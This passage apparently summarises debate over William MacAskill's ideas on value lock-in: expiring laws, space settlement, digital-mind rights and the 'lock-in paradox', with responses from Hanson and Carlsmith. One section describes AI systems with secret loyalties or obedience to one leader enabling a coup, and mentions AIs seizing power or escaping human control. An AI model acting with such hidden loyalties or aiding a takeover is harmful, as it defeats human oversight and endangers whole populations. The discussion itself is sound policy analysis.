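MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions end after a fixed period unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson made a similar argument when he wrote to James Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living.

A more recent example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. Its members began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones after five years. These took effect four years later. Other countries were more willing to join an American-led project because the original terms were temporary.

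Digital minds make it harder to choose an expiry date for a law. To minds running a thousand times faster than humans, 20 calendar years would feel like 20,000. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after computers had done a set amount of computation. This would stop fast minds from living under one law for thousands of their generations, but humans might have to renegotiate the law every week.

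Expiry dates would end good protections along with bad ones. If a treaty lapsed just as one country gained a large lead, that country could demand much better terms. Expiry dates are therefore most useful where people have little idea what the right answer is, and riskier for protections that weak groups would struggle to win again. They also wouldn't stop a ruler who can force everyone to vote for renewal.

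### Could people keep power spread out?

A small group could use AI to seize power without the cooperation of soldiers and officials. MacAskill draws on work by Tom Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who describe AI systems that openly obey one leader, have secret loyalties, or give a few people sole access to powerful cyberweapons and military planning. Governments could require AI to follow the law and to refuse to help with coups. They could also buy military AI from several companies and have more than one branch of government oversee it.

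Preventing existing autocracies from becoming dominant is harder, because some obvious methods increase another country's power. Export controls and better protection against theft would help democracies stay ahead of China, but might intensify the arms race. MacAskill also worries that a dominant democracy could become autocratic once its government no longer needed human workers or soldiers. He would prefer several countries to develop AGI together, or American allies to gain bargaining power by building more chip factories and data centres. If the United States did lead, it could promise to respect other countries' sovereignty and share the benefits, which would give them less reason to race.

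Others might see a single winner as safer. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes an argument that the United States should use its advantage before rivals catch up, which might spread Enlightenment values worldwide. The essay warns that central control could also permanently lock in values that much of humanity rejects. The case for a takeover depends on the winner keeping Enlightenment values once it no longer needs anyone's consent.

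### Who would get the stars?

If settled star systems are easy to defend, the first division of space may last indefinitely. A first-come rule would favour whoever was strongest when settlement began, while an auction would favour the richest. An equal division might be fairer, but people would still have to decide whether to count digital minds and future generations. All three methods could produce an equilibrium of competing values, but which values got a share would depend heavily on the method.

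There might be little time to choose. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small probes at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and every reachable galaxy. He thinks settlement may happen only a few years after people realise it is coming.

He suggests restrictions that would begin only when they became relevant, for example when the space economy reached 1% of the size of the Earth's. Seven more doublings would make it larger than the Earth's economy is now. Governments would have seven years to respond if it doubled every year, but only seven months if it doubled every month. They might need to agree on the details long before the restrictions took effect.

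An easier step would be to add a clause to new space laws requiring international agreement before anyone travelled beyond the solar system or claimed resources there. Few people would object now, because hardly anyone expects to go. But that lack of interest also means the clause might have little support when a powerful country wanted to break it.

Delay also has risks. People might miss some of the benefits of space, and while a law-abiding country waits, a less scrupulous one might claim everything.

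### What rights should digital minds have?

MacAskill expects nearly all future beings to be digital, so early decisions about their rights could affect most of the people who will ever live. Humans who became used to owning digital beings might not want to stop. The companies that build these beings could also train them not to ask for rights, which would make the problem easy to overlook.

The experts in Caviola and Saad's survey expected limited public sympathy for digital minds. They thought that ten years after the first digital mind, about half of citizens would want them to have basic protection from harm, and 30% would want them to have civil rights such as owning themselves.

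Protecting digital minds from cruelty seems easier to justify early than giving them the right to vote. If there were a million digital minds and their number doubled every year, they would outnumber today's eight billion humans in 13 years. With equal votes, they could then outvote all humans combined.

Giving AI systems economic rights, such as pay for their work, might slow AI progress and would give the systems less reason to seize power. But a country that acted alone in introducing such rights might fall behind one that didn't, and independent AIs with money could be harder for humans to control. MacAskill thinks laws on AI rights should be temporary, because nobody yet knows enough to settle them. This is sensible for voting rules but more troubling for a right not to be tortured, because if the first law wrongly denied that right, correcting it later would not undo the suffering.

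### The lock-in paradox

Nearly all these proposals need somebody to enforce them. MacAskill calls this the "lock-in paradox", because preventing a thorough lock-in means locking something in. A society could permanently protect free speech and the right to try different ways of life, while leaving other decisions to later generations. He doesn't think leaving everything alone would avoid the problem, because the ideologies with the strongest armies would try to suppress the others.

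In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson doubts that a single AI project could suddenly overtake everyone else. He worries more that a body meant to prevent lock-in, and strong enough to limit competition, would end up fixing everyone's values itself.

He also thinks many people want such regulation because they believe they already know the best values and fear that those values would lose in competition. He accepts that MacAskill is less confident about today's values, and that more deliberation probably wouldn't hurt. But he doubts that expert deliberation has done much to change values, so he expects little benefit in return for the danger.

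A made-up example shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose that without a regulator, there is a 20% chance that some power takes over and fixes its values during one century of rapid change, and no risk after that. A regulator reduces this chance to 5%, but has a 10% chance in each century of locking in its own values. With the regulator, the total risk of lock-in is 14.5% after one century, which is lower than 20%, but it rises to 23% after two centuries and 67% after ten.

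With these numbers, a regulator is worth having only if it disbands soon after the dangerous century. This supports MacAskill's preference for temporary institutions, but Hanson could reply that a body powerful enough to restrain every country could also refuse to disband. Someone who shares Hanson's doubts about sudden takeovers might put the risk without a regulator at only 5%, and in that case even a temporary regulator makes things worse.

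The regulator would be less dangerous if it had no army of its own. Countries could instead rely on the treaty-obeying AIs that MacAskill imagines, so that no central office could change the rules. But a serious mistake in the treaty might then be almost impossible to correct.

Carlsmith finds both sides of this trade-off frightening. Too little control might let locust-like values win, while too much could make the world totalitarian, or just stagnant and incompetent, like a monopoly that keeps out anyone with a better idea. He warns that supporters of central control tend to imagine their favourite version of it, but might get a much worse one.

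He also isn't sure anyone could control competition well enough. The authorities would have to anticipate new threats and prevent their own values from drifting, while still allowing people to learn and explore. Selection would continue inside firms, governments and individual minds. An official meant to seek power only to protect others might gradually come to want it for its own sake, and such officials might be the ones who got promoted.

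Even so, Carlsmith wants limits on at least locust-like values. A member of his audience suggested an agreement to allow all values except those. Carlsmith agreed that this would help if only a few kinds of values were dangerous, but said people would first have to check for other ways good values might be at a disadvantage. Banning a few kinds of mind could also require a lot of surveillance, since the authorities would need to know what everyone with enough computing power was building. If space were easy to defend, they could safely miss some locusts. The commenter who considers this likely still favours precautions while nobody is certain, which would mean setting up the surveillance before anyone knew whether it was necessary.
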